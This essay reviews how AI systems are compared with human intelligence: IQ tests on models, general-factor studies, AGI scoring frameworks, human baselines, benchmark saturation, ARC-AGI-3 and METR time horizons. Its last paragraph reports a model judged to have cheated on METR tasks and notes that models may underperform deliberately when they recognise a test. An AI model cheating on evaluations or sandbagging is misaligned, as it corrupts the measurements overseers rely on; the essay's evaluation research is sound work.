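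Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues used a much broader test, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026). Clinical psychologists marked the answers of six models from 2023 and 2024. Human scores on each of the three parts in this table average 100, with a standard deviation of 15.

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
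|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

GPT-4 Turbo did better than 999 people in 1,000 at remembering digits and worse than 999 in 1,000 at working out what is missing from a picture. No bright adult shows both results, so the average of its three scores, 112, misleadingly suggests a fairly bright adult. The models did not take the Wechsler test's fourth part, on processing speed. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), an earlier study with the same test, explains that there was no clear way to give this part to a model and keep the comparison with human norms valid.

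Galatzer-Levy and colleagues then wrote harder versions of the tasks. The longest Wechsler memory question has nine items, while theirs go up to 1,600. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, answered every memory question correctly. On algebra problems about balancing scales, it got 97% right whether they were presented in words or pictures. Gemini 1.5 Flash had scored 46% in words and 31% in pictures.

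The paper attributes models' weakness with pictures partly to how they are built, and suggests that making them larger may not be enough to fix it. This explanation fits poorly with the paper's algebra results, since the newest model did equally well on both versions. It fits better with the results on two other picture tasks, completing patterns and finding what was missing from an image, where Gemini 3.1 Pro got only about 80% right.

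### Why a short test works for people

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A correlation of 1 means that two tests rank people in the same order, and a correlation of 0 means that a person's result on one doesn't help predict their result on the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. At a correlation of 0.5, people who score two standard deviations above average on one test score, on average, one standard deviation above average on another.

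Psychologists use factor analysis, a statistical technique, to look for a few underlying dimensions that could account for many correlations. In people, one dimension accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores across a set of tests. Spearman called it *g*, for general intelligence.

A score on one test is still a poor guide to the score on another, but totals across several tests predict each other much better. If every pair of mental tests correlates at r, the total on k tests correlates with the total on k other tests at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.5 and k at 10, the correlation is 0.91. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which the *g* factors from independently built sets of tests correlated above 0.95.

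A short test is enough because people's abilities are related. A psychologist who spends an hour giving someone ten tasks also learns roughly how that person would rank on ten others. If abilities were unrelated, the psychologist would have to test each one separately.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the correlations. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that tests correlate because they draw on some of the same ones. It makes little difference who was right when predicting a person's results, because the correlations exist either way. But neither theory gives a reason to expect the same correlations in something other than a human brain, so they have to be measured again for AI systems.

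### A general factor among AI models

Ilić and Gignac collected the scores of 591 language models on 12 benchmarks, after removing near-copies from a set of 3,862 models on a public website. Every benchmark correlated positively with the rest, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, more than the corresponding factor, *g*, does in people.

Krakauer gathered results for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though with many gaps. Among the 19 models with results on all five main benchmarks, the first factor accounted for 90% of the variation. Some of this reflects progress, because later models were better than early ones at everything. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor still accounted for 77%. It may also reflect that models learn from much the same text and that companies try to do well on the same benchmarks.

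Krakauer also suspects that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four newer ones. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if their scores were random.

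A second piece of evidence for specialisation is weaker than it looks, because the method itself tends to produce negative correlations. When Krakauer removed the general factor from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks became negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24, as if being better at one made a model worse at another. But all five benchmarks contributed about equally to the factor, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's average score. Each model's five remainders must then add up to roughly zero, and any five quantities that add up to zero and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of about −0.25.

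AI models seem to have a general factor, but that doesn't mean a short test can show whether they have surpassed people. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 on mathematics, and 5, 10 and 15 on counting objects. Across these models the two tests correlate perfectly, and one factor accounts for all the variation. If people average 50 on mathematics and 95 on counting, every model is ahead of the human average in mathematics and far behind it in counting. The correlation shows that the models that are better at mathematics are also better at counting, but it doesn't show how any of them compare with people.

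Ilić and Gignac mention a proposal to define AGI as the existence of such a factor, not as a level of ability. This matches how psychologists use "general intelligence", but a group of very weak models could then count as having AGI. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning how much the models learned in training.

### Whether the test measures the same thing

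Before psychologists compare two groups on a test, they check for measurement invariance. A test has this property if two people with the same ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard definition, which in simplified notation is

F(score | ability, group) = F(score | ability).

F is the distribution of scores, and the equation means that people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whatever group they belong to. A history exam written in English fails this condition if some candidates are still learning English, because they will score lower than native speakers who know the same amount of history.

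Training on test material breaks invariance in a similar way. Psychologists often model a score as α + λ × ability + error, where ability is measured in standard deviations from the average, α is the score of someone with average ability, and λ is how much the score rises with each standard deviation. If α is 10 and λ is 3 for people, then, ignoring the error, a person who scores 16 is two standard deviations above average.

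Now suppose a model has practised on thousands of similar puzzles, which raises α to 13. If it scores 16, its ability is only one standard deviation above average. If it has memorised the answers, λ is zero and it will score 16 whatever its ability. The usual conversion from scores to ability works only for test-takers who have had about as much practice as the people in the original sample.

The website Tracking AI tries to limit this problem by using unpublished questions alongside the public Mensa Norway test. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the unpublished one. About one in 120 people scores as high as 136, and about one in seven as high as 116. Memorised questions could explain this gap, but CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* describes the unpublished test as harder, so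 they may not explain all of it. GPT-5.6 got its 136 on the unpublished questions, which it is unlikely to have memorised, though it may have practised on many similar puzzles.

Invariance can also fail without any such practice. In the usual test of memory for digits, a person hears a list once and has to keep it in mind. A model receives the list as text and can consult it while answering. A person with the list on paper and enough patience could also pick out the matching sequence of 1,600 digits. Gemini's perfect results on the long lists therefore show that it can compare texts accurately, but they are not much evidence of working memory.

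The clearest statistical evidence comes from personality questionnaires. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study by Meyer and colleagues that covered 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Such questionnaires include opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree more with one kind agree less with the other, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Among models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, because models that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite.

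*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes other research in which models' answers to a questionnaire passed a common consistency check but did not form the five traits that it measures in people. These results show that a questionnaire that works well for people can measure something else in a model. A habit of agreeing with statements can't produce a high IQ score, though, because IQ questions have right answers.

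Sühr and colleagues compare giving an AI an IQ test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead. They want researchers to stop evaluating AI with tests made for people and instead develop tests specifically for it.

Their argument is convincing against the claim that a model has an IQ of 136 in the sense that a person does. It is weaker against a direct comparison between the model and people. If a model solves more new puzzles than 99% of people do under the same conditions, it is better than they are at those puzzles, whatever ability it uses. But the score can't support a conclusion about tasks that the model has not tried.

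### Ten abilities with ten points each

The obvious remedy is to test many more abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major IQ tests now follow. The theory draws on a century of factor analyses and arranges human abilities in three levels, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and narrow abilities such as mental rotation at the bottom.

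Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities and give each a maximum of 10 points, so that 100% means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
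| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a set of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and don't invent facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
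| Speed | React quickly to a sound or a colour | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability's points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning has four points for induction (finding a rule from examples), two for deduction, two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 got half the points for induction, none for adapting and full marks for the rest.

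Assessors try out tasks of each kind, using the best tests available, and judge whether the system can do them. Because there is no fixed set of questions, it is harder for a company to train a model for the test, but different assessors may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend rewording questions, in case a model has seen them before.

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage because they kept almost nothing from one conversation to the next. Developers get around this by letting a model reread large amounts of text each time. Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides the weakness and will not work for tasks that depend on weeks of experience.

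The zero also shows why a high IQ score can wrongly suggest that a machine has surpassed human intelligence. IQ tests exist to rank people, so there is little reason to test things that nearly everyone can do, such as remembering yesterday. The American patient Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, yet he scored above average on an IQ test. A test that omits such basic abilities may be adequate for comparing healthy people, but it can miss a machine's most important weaknesses.

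Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered all ten areas, and that many educated adults would fall short of it. GPT-5's total of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it is slightly more than halfway to an average adult. The total also can't show how far a system has surpassed people. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in that area.

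On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues list totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and newer models would probably score higher than GPT-5 on some parts of the test. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require finding a rule from a few examples, the best version of GPT-5 scored about 18%. ARC Prize lists GPT-6, released in September 2026, at 95%. But even full marks for on-the-spot reasoning would raise GPT-5's total only from 57% to 60%, because most of the missing points were for memory, vision and speed.

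### A stricter average of the same scores

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can mislead, since a system could score 90% while being unable to remember anything new. They also accept that other weights would be reasonable, which is part of the wider problem of combining uneven abilities. Fourati keeps the ten abilities equally important but varies how far strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The tool is the generalised mean of n scores,

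M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls towards zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p becomes more negative, the weakest scores count for more. For scores of 90 and 10, the mean is 50 when p is 1, 40 when p is 0.5, 30 when p is 0 and 18 when p is −1. As p falls further, the mean approaches 10, the lower score.

| Value of p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
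|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all values from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the average of the ten published scores. Fourati recommends the stricter measure in the last row, which puts GPT-5 only about a quarter of the way to AGI, while the ordinary average puts it more than halfway. GPT-5 never ranks below GPT-4, but the stricter measure makes the relative progress between them look larger, with the score more than tripling instead of roughly doubling.

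GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on how zero scores are handled. A geometric mean multiplies the scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. Replacing them with 1% of full marks instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 39%. The recommended measure is an average that includes the geometric mean, so it also depends on this choice.

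For the same reason, improving one score can greatly raise the geometric mean. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 3 points out of 10, its ordinary average would rise by three percentage points, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54%.

Fourati supports the 24% by pointing out that it is close to GPT-5's 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because the two percentages are on different scales and needn't agree. GPT-6 scored 95% on the same puzzles, which doesn't show that it is 95% of the way to AGI.

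### What the 99th percentile would establish

The Google DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues does not give a total score. Its ten faculties overlap with those Hendrycks and colleagues use, but include attention, metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties. Speed, which depends partly on hardware and network connections, is not one of the ten, though Burnell and colleagues still want evaluators to measure it.

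The protocol begins with a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be unpublished, so that no model can have trained on them, and an independent organisation should audit the tasks and the results. They should range from easy to very hard for people, and their formats should vary so that the results don't depend on the quirks of one format. A representative sample of adults then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools as the system. The result for each faculty is the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms.

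This approach fixes several faults of ordinary IQ scores for AI. It specifies which people the system is compared with, uses tasks that are new to the system, and prevents one strong ability from hiding a weak one. But it was still a proposal in March 2026. The profiles in the paper belong to imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

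Suppose a system reached the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, equivalent to an IQ of about 135 on each. Few people score that high on all ten. If the correlation between each pair of faculties were 0.5, only about one adult in 100,000 would. The result would be strong evidence that the system had passed the median human on every ability, even allowing for considerable measurement error.

Outperforming about 99% of a sample of adults on each cognitive faculty would not show that a system was better than the best people at anything. In a country with 100 million adults like those in the sample, about a million would still outperform the system on each faculty. The result also wouldn't show whether the system could do a particular job. Burnell and colleagues say that anyone who plans to use a system for a job should test it on that job.

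They consider a stricter standard, in which the system must match the best person in the sample on every faculty, but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. The maximum also depends on how many people take part. The best of 1,000 people would typically have an IQ of about 148, and the best of 100,000 about 165, so a system could no longer meet the standard just because the researchers recruited more people.

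### Should the categories be human ones?

Human categories have an advantage for judging whether AI has surpassed people. They come from long study of the only clear example of general intelligence, and they make it harder to overlook something that people can do. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties to fail at some real tasks that most people can manage. A list based on what AI does well could miss such weaknesses.

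Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory groups tasks by how performance on them varies from person to person, and performance may vary differently among models. In Krakauer's data, after the general factor was removed, scores on school arithmetic problems varied with scores on programming, and scores on competition mathematics varied with scores on graduate-level science. The theory puts both kinds of mathematics in one category. The finding is tentative because the data cover only 19 models, but if it holds, a single mathematics score would be less informative about a model than about a person.

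Human categories can also leave out abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to have cognitive processes with no human counterpart. One example might be merging what a thousand copies of a model have learned separately. A profile of ten human faculties would reflect such an ability only if it helped with one of the tasks, so a system could surpass people in an important way without any change in its scores.

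Tests made for AI avoid some of these problems but have others. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues used an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, as the reference point for their harder test so that the test could still distinguish between models that had passed the top of the human scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro already gets full marks on four of the test's nine parts, and the researchers expect to need new questions and norms regularly. A high score on such a test shows that a model is better than other models, but to find out whether it is also better than people, someone would have to give people the same questions.

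## Test scores compared with human scores

Most benchmark makers either don't give people the same questions as the AI or don't record how they did it. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers that introduce tests of how well AI answers questions about pictures. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave a score but not the number of people behind it. Only one paper stated a time limit for the people tested, and only one stated the resolution of their screens.

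A human baseline comes from an experiment on people. The experimenters decide whom to test, what to pay them, how long to give them, which tools to allow and how to combine their answers. Any of these decisions can change the human score enough to reverse the comparison with the AI system, so nobody can tell what "better than humans" means on these tests without knowing what the experimenters decided.

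### What moves a human baseline

Kang and colleagues measured how much viewing conditions matter. They took 960 questions from ten existing benchmarks, reduced most of them to two answer choices, and collected 35,136 answers from 153 participants. Participants saw a picture either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short to move the eyes, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either before the picture or only after it.

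| Time to look at the picture | When people read the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the picture | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the picture | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | After the picture | 75.8% |
| As long as they liked | Before the picture | 81.0% |

Twenty AI models answered the same questions. Thirteen of them beat people who glimpsed each picture before they knew the question, but only six beat people who read the question first and looked as long as they liked. The other seven of those thirteen did better or worse than people depending only on how the people were tested.

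The percentages understate the difference between the conditions, because someone who saw nothing would still get half of the two-option questions right by guessing. If people either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew about 34% of the answers under the hardest conditions and about 62% under the easiest.

Kang and colleagues recommend the easiest condition as the standard because a model also receives the question and picture together and can process both before it answers. This choice is reasonable, but the resulting scores do not show the best people can do. V*, one of the ten benchmarks, asks about small details in large photographs. Its makers reported a human score of 98.95%, while participants in the new study, who could not zoom in, scored at most 60.6%. A model that scored 80% on V* would be far below the first human baseline and far above the second.

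The number of answer options also affects scores. When Kang and colleagues restored the original options on 192 questions, giving up to five choices instead of two, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points and model accuracy by 18 to 26. Comparing people who choose from two options with a model that chooses from five would put the model at a large disadvantage. The study is useful for showing how much the human score can change, but it provides little evidence about how the best models of late 2026 compare with people, because most of the 20 models tested were small or at least a year old.

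Researchers can raise a baseline further by combining people's answers. If five people each have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. Both are legitimate human scores, but the higher one is for a group of five rather than an individual.

### Two early false alarms

In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, that a neural network had surpassed human performance on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The network made five guesses for each photograph and was marked wrong only if all five were incorrect. Its error rate was 4.94%, compared with a human error rate of 5.1%.

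The human figure came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student, who practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 more. A second person, who had practised on only 100, was wrong about 12% of the time. With a sample of 1,500, chance can easily move an error rate by half a percentage point, which is three times the gap between Karpathy and the network. The categories also included more than a hundred breeds of dog, so scores depended partly on knowledge that few people have.

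Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not mean machines were generally better than people at recognising objects, and noted that the network still made mistakes no person would. Their narrow claim was roughly right, since the network had matched one well-practised person at one task. It misled only readers who took it as a claim about vision in general.

The next false alarms came from language tests. SuperGLUE, a set of ten tasks released in 2019, was meant to be hard for the systems of its day, but within about eighteen months the best systems outscored people. By 2023, people ranked eighth, and systems beat them on six of the ten tasks. That year, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues investigated how SuperGLUE's makers had obtained the human scores, in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*

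Systems took the full test on each task, while people usually answered a random sample of 100 questions, which on one task was 3% of the total. The makers combined people's answers by majority vote on some tasks and averaged individual scores on another. On SQuAD, a separate test of reading comprehension, one person's answer was compared with other people's, so two people who highlighted slightly different but equally good phrases could count as disagreeing. Declerck and colleagues think this probably made people look worse than they were.

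Pay for the human test-takers ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour where the test makers disclosed it. On the task that paid $3.60, the best system scored 96.4 and people scored 91.7. On two of the tasks that paid $23.75, people scored 100. People who earn $3.60 an hour have little reason to work carefully, but these numbers can't show how much pay mattered because the tasks were different.

The answer keys also contained mistakes. One passage explained that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but when the question asked whether it is bad to wash one's hair with shower gel, the answer marked correct was yes. A careful reader loses a point here, while a system trained on thousands of similar questions may learn the habits of the people who wrote the key.

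ChatGPT was a useful check because nobody had trained it specifically for the SuperGLUE tasks. On one that requires choosing between two possible causes or effects, it scored 58, while people scored 100 and the best specialised systems 99. The specialised systems' high SuperGLUE scores did not show that computers understood language better than people. Similarly, claims at the time that machine translation had reached human parity depended on who was judging.

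### When a benchmark runs out of questions

These benchmarks had also become saturated, with the best systems scoring so high that the tests could no longer separate them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to genetics. The best model scored 43.9% when the test appeared in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. After that, companies mostly stopped reporting MMLU scores.

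About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model that gave the correct answer to every question would score around 93% against the answer key. A score of 98% would suggest that the model had been trained on the answer key rather than that it had more knowledge.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express the cause of saturation in a formula. In simplified notation, the power of a question to separate systems is

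φ(difficulty − ability) × (1 − exposure).

The function φ is highest when difficulty equals ability, and exposure runs from 0 for an entirely new question to 1 for one that developers or models can fully predict. A question is therefore most informative when it is about as hard as the best systems can manage and nobody has trained a model on it.

Suppose the chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)), and two systems have abilities of 3 and 4. On questions with a difficulty of 0, they succeed 95% and 98% of the time, so a test made of such questions barely distinguishes them. At a difficulty of 3.5, they succeed 38% and 62% of the time, and at 10, both almost always fail. Each improvement in AI makes some questions uninformative, and writing their replacements takes cleverer authors. Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of writing such questions to rise faster and faster,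 but they assume this in their formula and don't prove it.

Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025 with specialist questions in many academic subjects, was meant to get ahead of this process. According to Lee, the top score was 13.4% at first and 44.7% by April 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives a score of 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, and in November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The last two models could use tools, which may account for part of the rise.

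It is hard to say which human score to compare these results with. Almost anyone would fail the whole exam, because nobody specializes in every subject, and models surpassed that baseline long ago. A panel that included everyone who wrote a question would get nearly everything right, because they also wrote the answer key. Sensible baselines lie between these extremes, such as a panel with one specialist per subject, none of whom has seen the questions. If a model beat all of those specialists, that would be evidence that it knew more than the experts in each field, at least on questions with short, definite answers.

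### Right once or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and uses questions that most people find easy. Four people, using only pen and paper or a plain notepad, answered each of 315 draft questions, and 80.3% of their answers were right. The researchers then removed every question that fewer than three of the four had answered correctly, and many others that were ambiguous or had other faults. On the remaining 136 questions, 90.8% of the same people's answers were right, so removing questions raised the human score by 10.5 percentage points.

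On a single try, the best five models got between 96% and 98% of the final questions right, making fewer mistakes than the people did. The researchers had built the test from questions that earlier models got wrong. The models also answered three variants of each question and scored about as well on them as on the originals.

The results look less impressive on the strict score, which requires a model to get all sixteen attempts at a group of questions right. The top five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 92.4%. People's single-try score of 90.8% gives a rough idea of how they might do. If their errors were independent, they would get all sixteen answers right only about 21% of the time. If people who could answer one question in a group could always answer the whole group, the figure would be about 91%. The models' 86% could therefore be much better than people's score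 or somewhat worse.

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are clearly not independent. It was right 97.8% of the time on one try, and with independent errors it would have had a perfect record on only about 70% of the groups. It had a perfect record on many more because it nearly always failed on the same few questions. Such a model is more dependable than its error rate suggests, as long as its users can learn which questions not to give it.

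Other models are less consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try but by 29.4 points on the strict score. On average across the 18 models, about half of the points lost on the strict score came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

People and models also do badly on different types of question. Across 19 types, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest areas, but people found them easy. Changing the mix of questions would therefore change the overall comparison, with more logic puzzles favouring the models and more pictures favouring people.

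More thinking time can raise models' scores, much as more looking time can raise people's, but the gain depends on the kind of task. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. People in the study by Kang and colleagues scored 8.8 points higher when they could look for longer, perhaps because they looked again, whereas a model that has misread a picture may only reason for longer about its mistake.

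### Games without instructions

Both of these exams use questions that a model answers in one go. ARC-AGI-3's games test how efficiently a player learns, in line with Chollet's view of intelligence. Each game is shown on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that nobody could win by recognising a picture of a key or knowing that green means "go".

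To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco. It paid them a little over $100 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. Each person had one attempt at a game. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software for playing such games, reports that the organisers limited attempts to at most 30 minutes. Someone stuck on a hard game could probably earn more by giving up and trying another, so the results may understate what a more patient player could do.

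ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person would finish them all. In the results for the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Two of these games had only two finishers each.

The scoring compares the number of actions a model takes with the median among people who completed the same level:

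score for a level = (human actions ÷ model actions)².

A cap on each level's score stops one very efficient performance from dominating the total. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more because they require players to combine what they have learned.

This baseline is higher than typical human performance because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. The formula also penalizes extra actions heavily. A model that finished every level but took five times as many actions as people would score just 4%. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% and no other model did better, but that score did not mean it could solve one game in 200.

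Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize found that this mattered more than reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort without it.

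A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra's score came with the adapter, while Sol's came from the standard setup. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which is still a very large improvement.

The human baseline favours counting Astra's higher score, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago without having to write it down. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has a handicap that no player in the baseline had. ARC Prize originally kept results that relied on added software off its official leaderboard, because developers can build the solution into that software. In one early test, special software raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Astra's adapter only manages memory and contains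 no strategy for these games, so that objection applies much less to it.

With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games, and it acknowledged that it was wrong. But Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize had paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

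By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The benchmark had gone from nearly impossible to saturated in eight months. ARC Prize said that saturating it was not "proof of achieving AGI", because the games, unlike much of the real world, have fixed rules, predictable effects and a definite end.

Companies may also have trained on similar material. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on its earlier puzzles, the model correctly referred to colours by the puzzles' code numbers, though its instructions hadn't mentioned them. Most of the games in ARC-AGI-3 are private and deliberately unlike the public ones, so Astra probably didn't get its score through direct memorisation. The possibility that practice on thousands of other invented games helped is harder to rule out. But human players had years of practice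 at games too, and a system that can learn a new game with half as many actions as a person has surpassed people at something that until recently looked like a good sign of general intelligence.

### Measuring difficulty in hours

Percentage scores can't exceed 100, and scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, tried to avoid both problems by measuring task length by how long people take. It pays professionals to do software tasks, records how long they need, and finds the task length at which an AI agent's success rate falls to 50%. This length is the agent's 50% time horizon.

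METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it estimates the horizon. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the time the task takes people, h is the horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

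The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of about this length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The scale depends on which people METR times. Its contractors have about five years of relevant experience but have never seen the code they are working on, so METR compares them to new employees and thinks insiders would be faster. But METR averages only the times of people who completed the task, which leaves out anyone who would have needed much longer and makes some hard tasks look shorter than they are.

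According to Lee, the horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Estimates then became much less precise. In May, METR said only that the horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection were at least 16 hours long.

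To locate an agent's horizon, the task length at which the agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails. Otherwise, it has to guess how the curve continues. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of eight-hour tasks and METR has nothing longer. If b, the steepness of the curve, is 2, the horizon is 24 hours, and if b is 1, it is 72 hours. Both curves fit the eight-hour result, so only longer tasks could show which is right.

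Small changes therefore have large effects. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an early estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates.

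In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and judged that the model had cheated in many attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The lower figure is better evidence of what the model could do honestly, though it may be too low, because the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. Models often recognise that they are being tested and could do badly on purpose, so a low score is generally weaker evidence about ability than an honestly earned high score.

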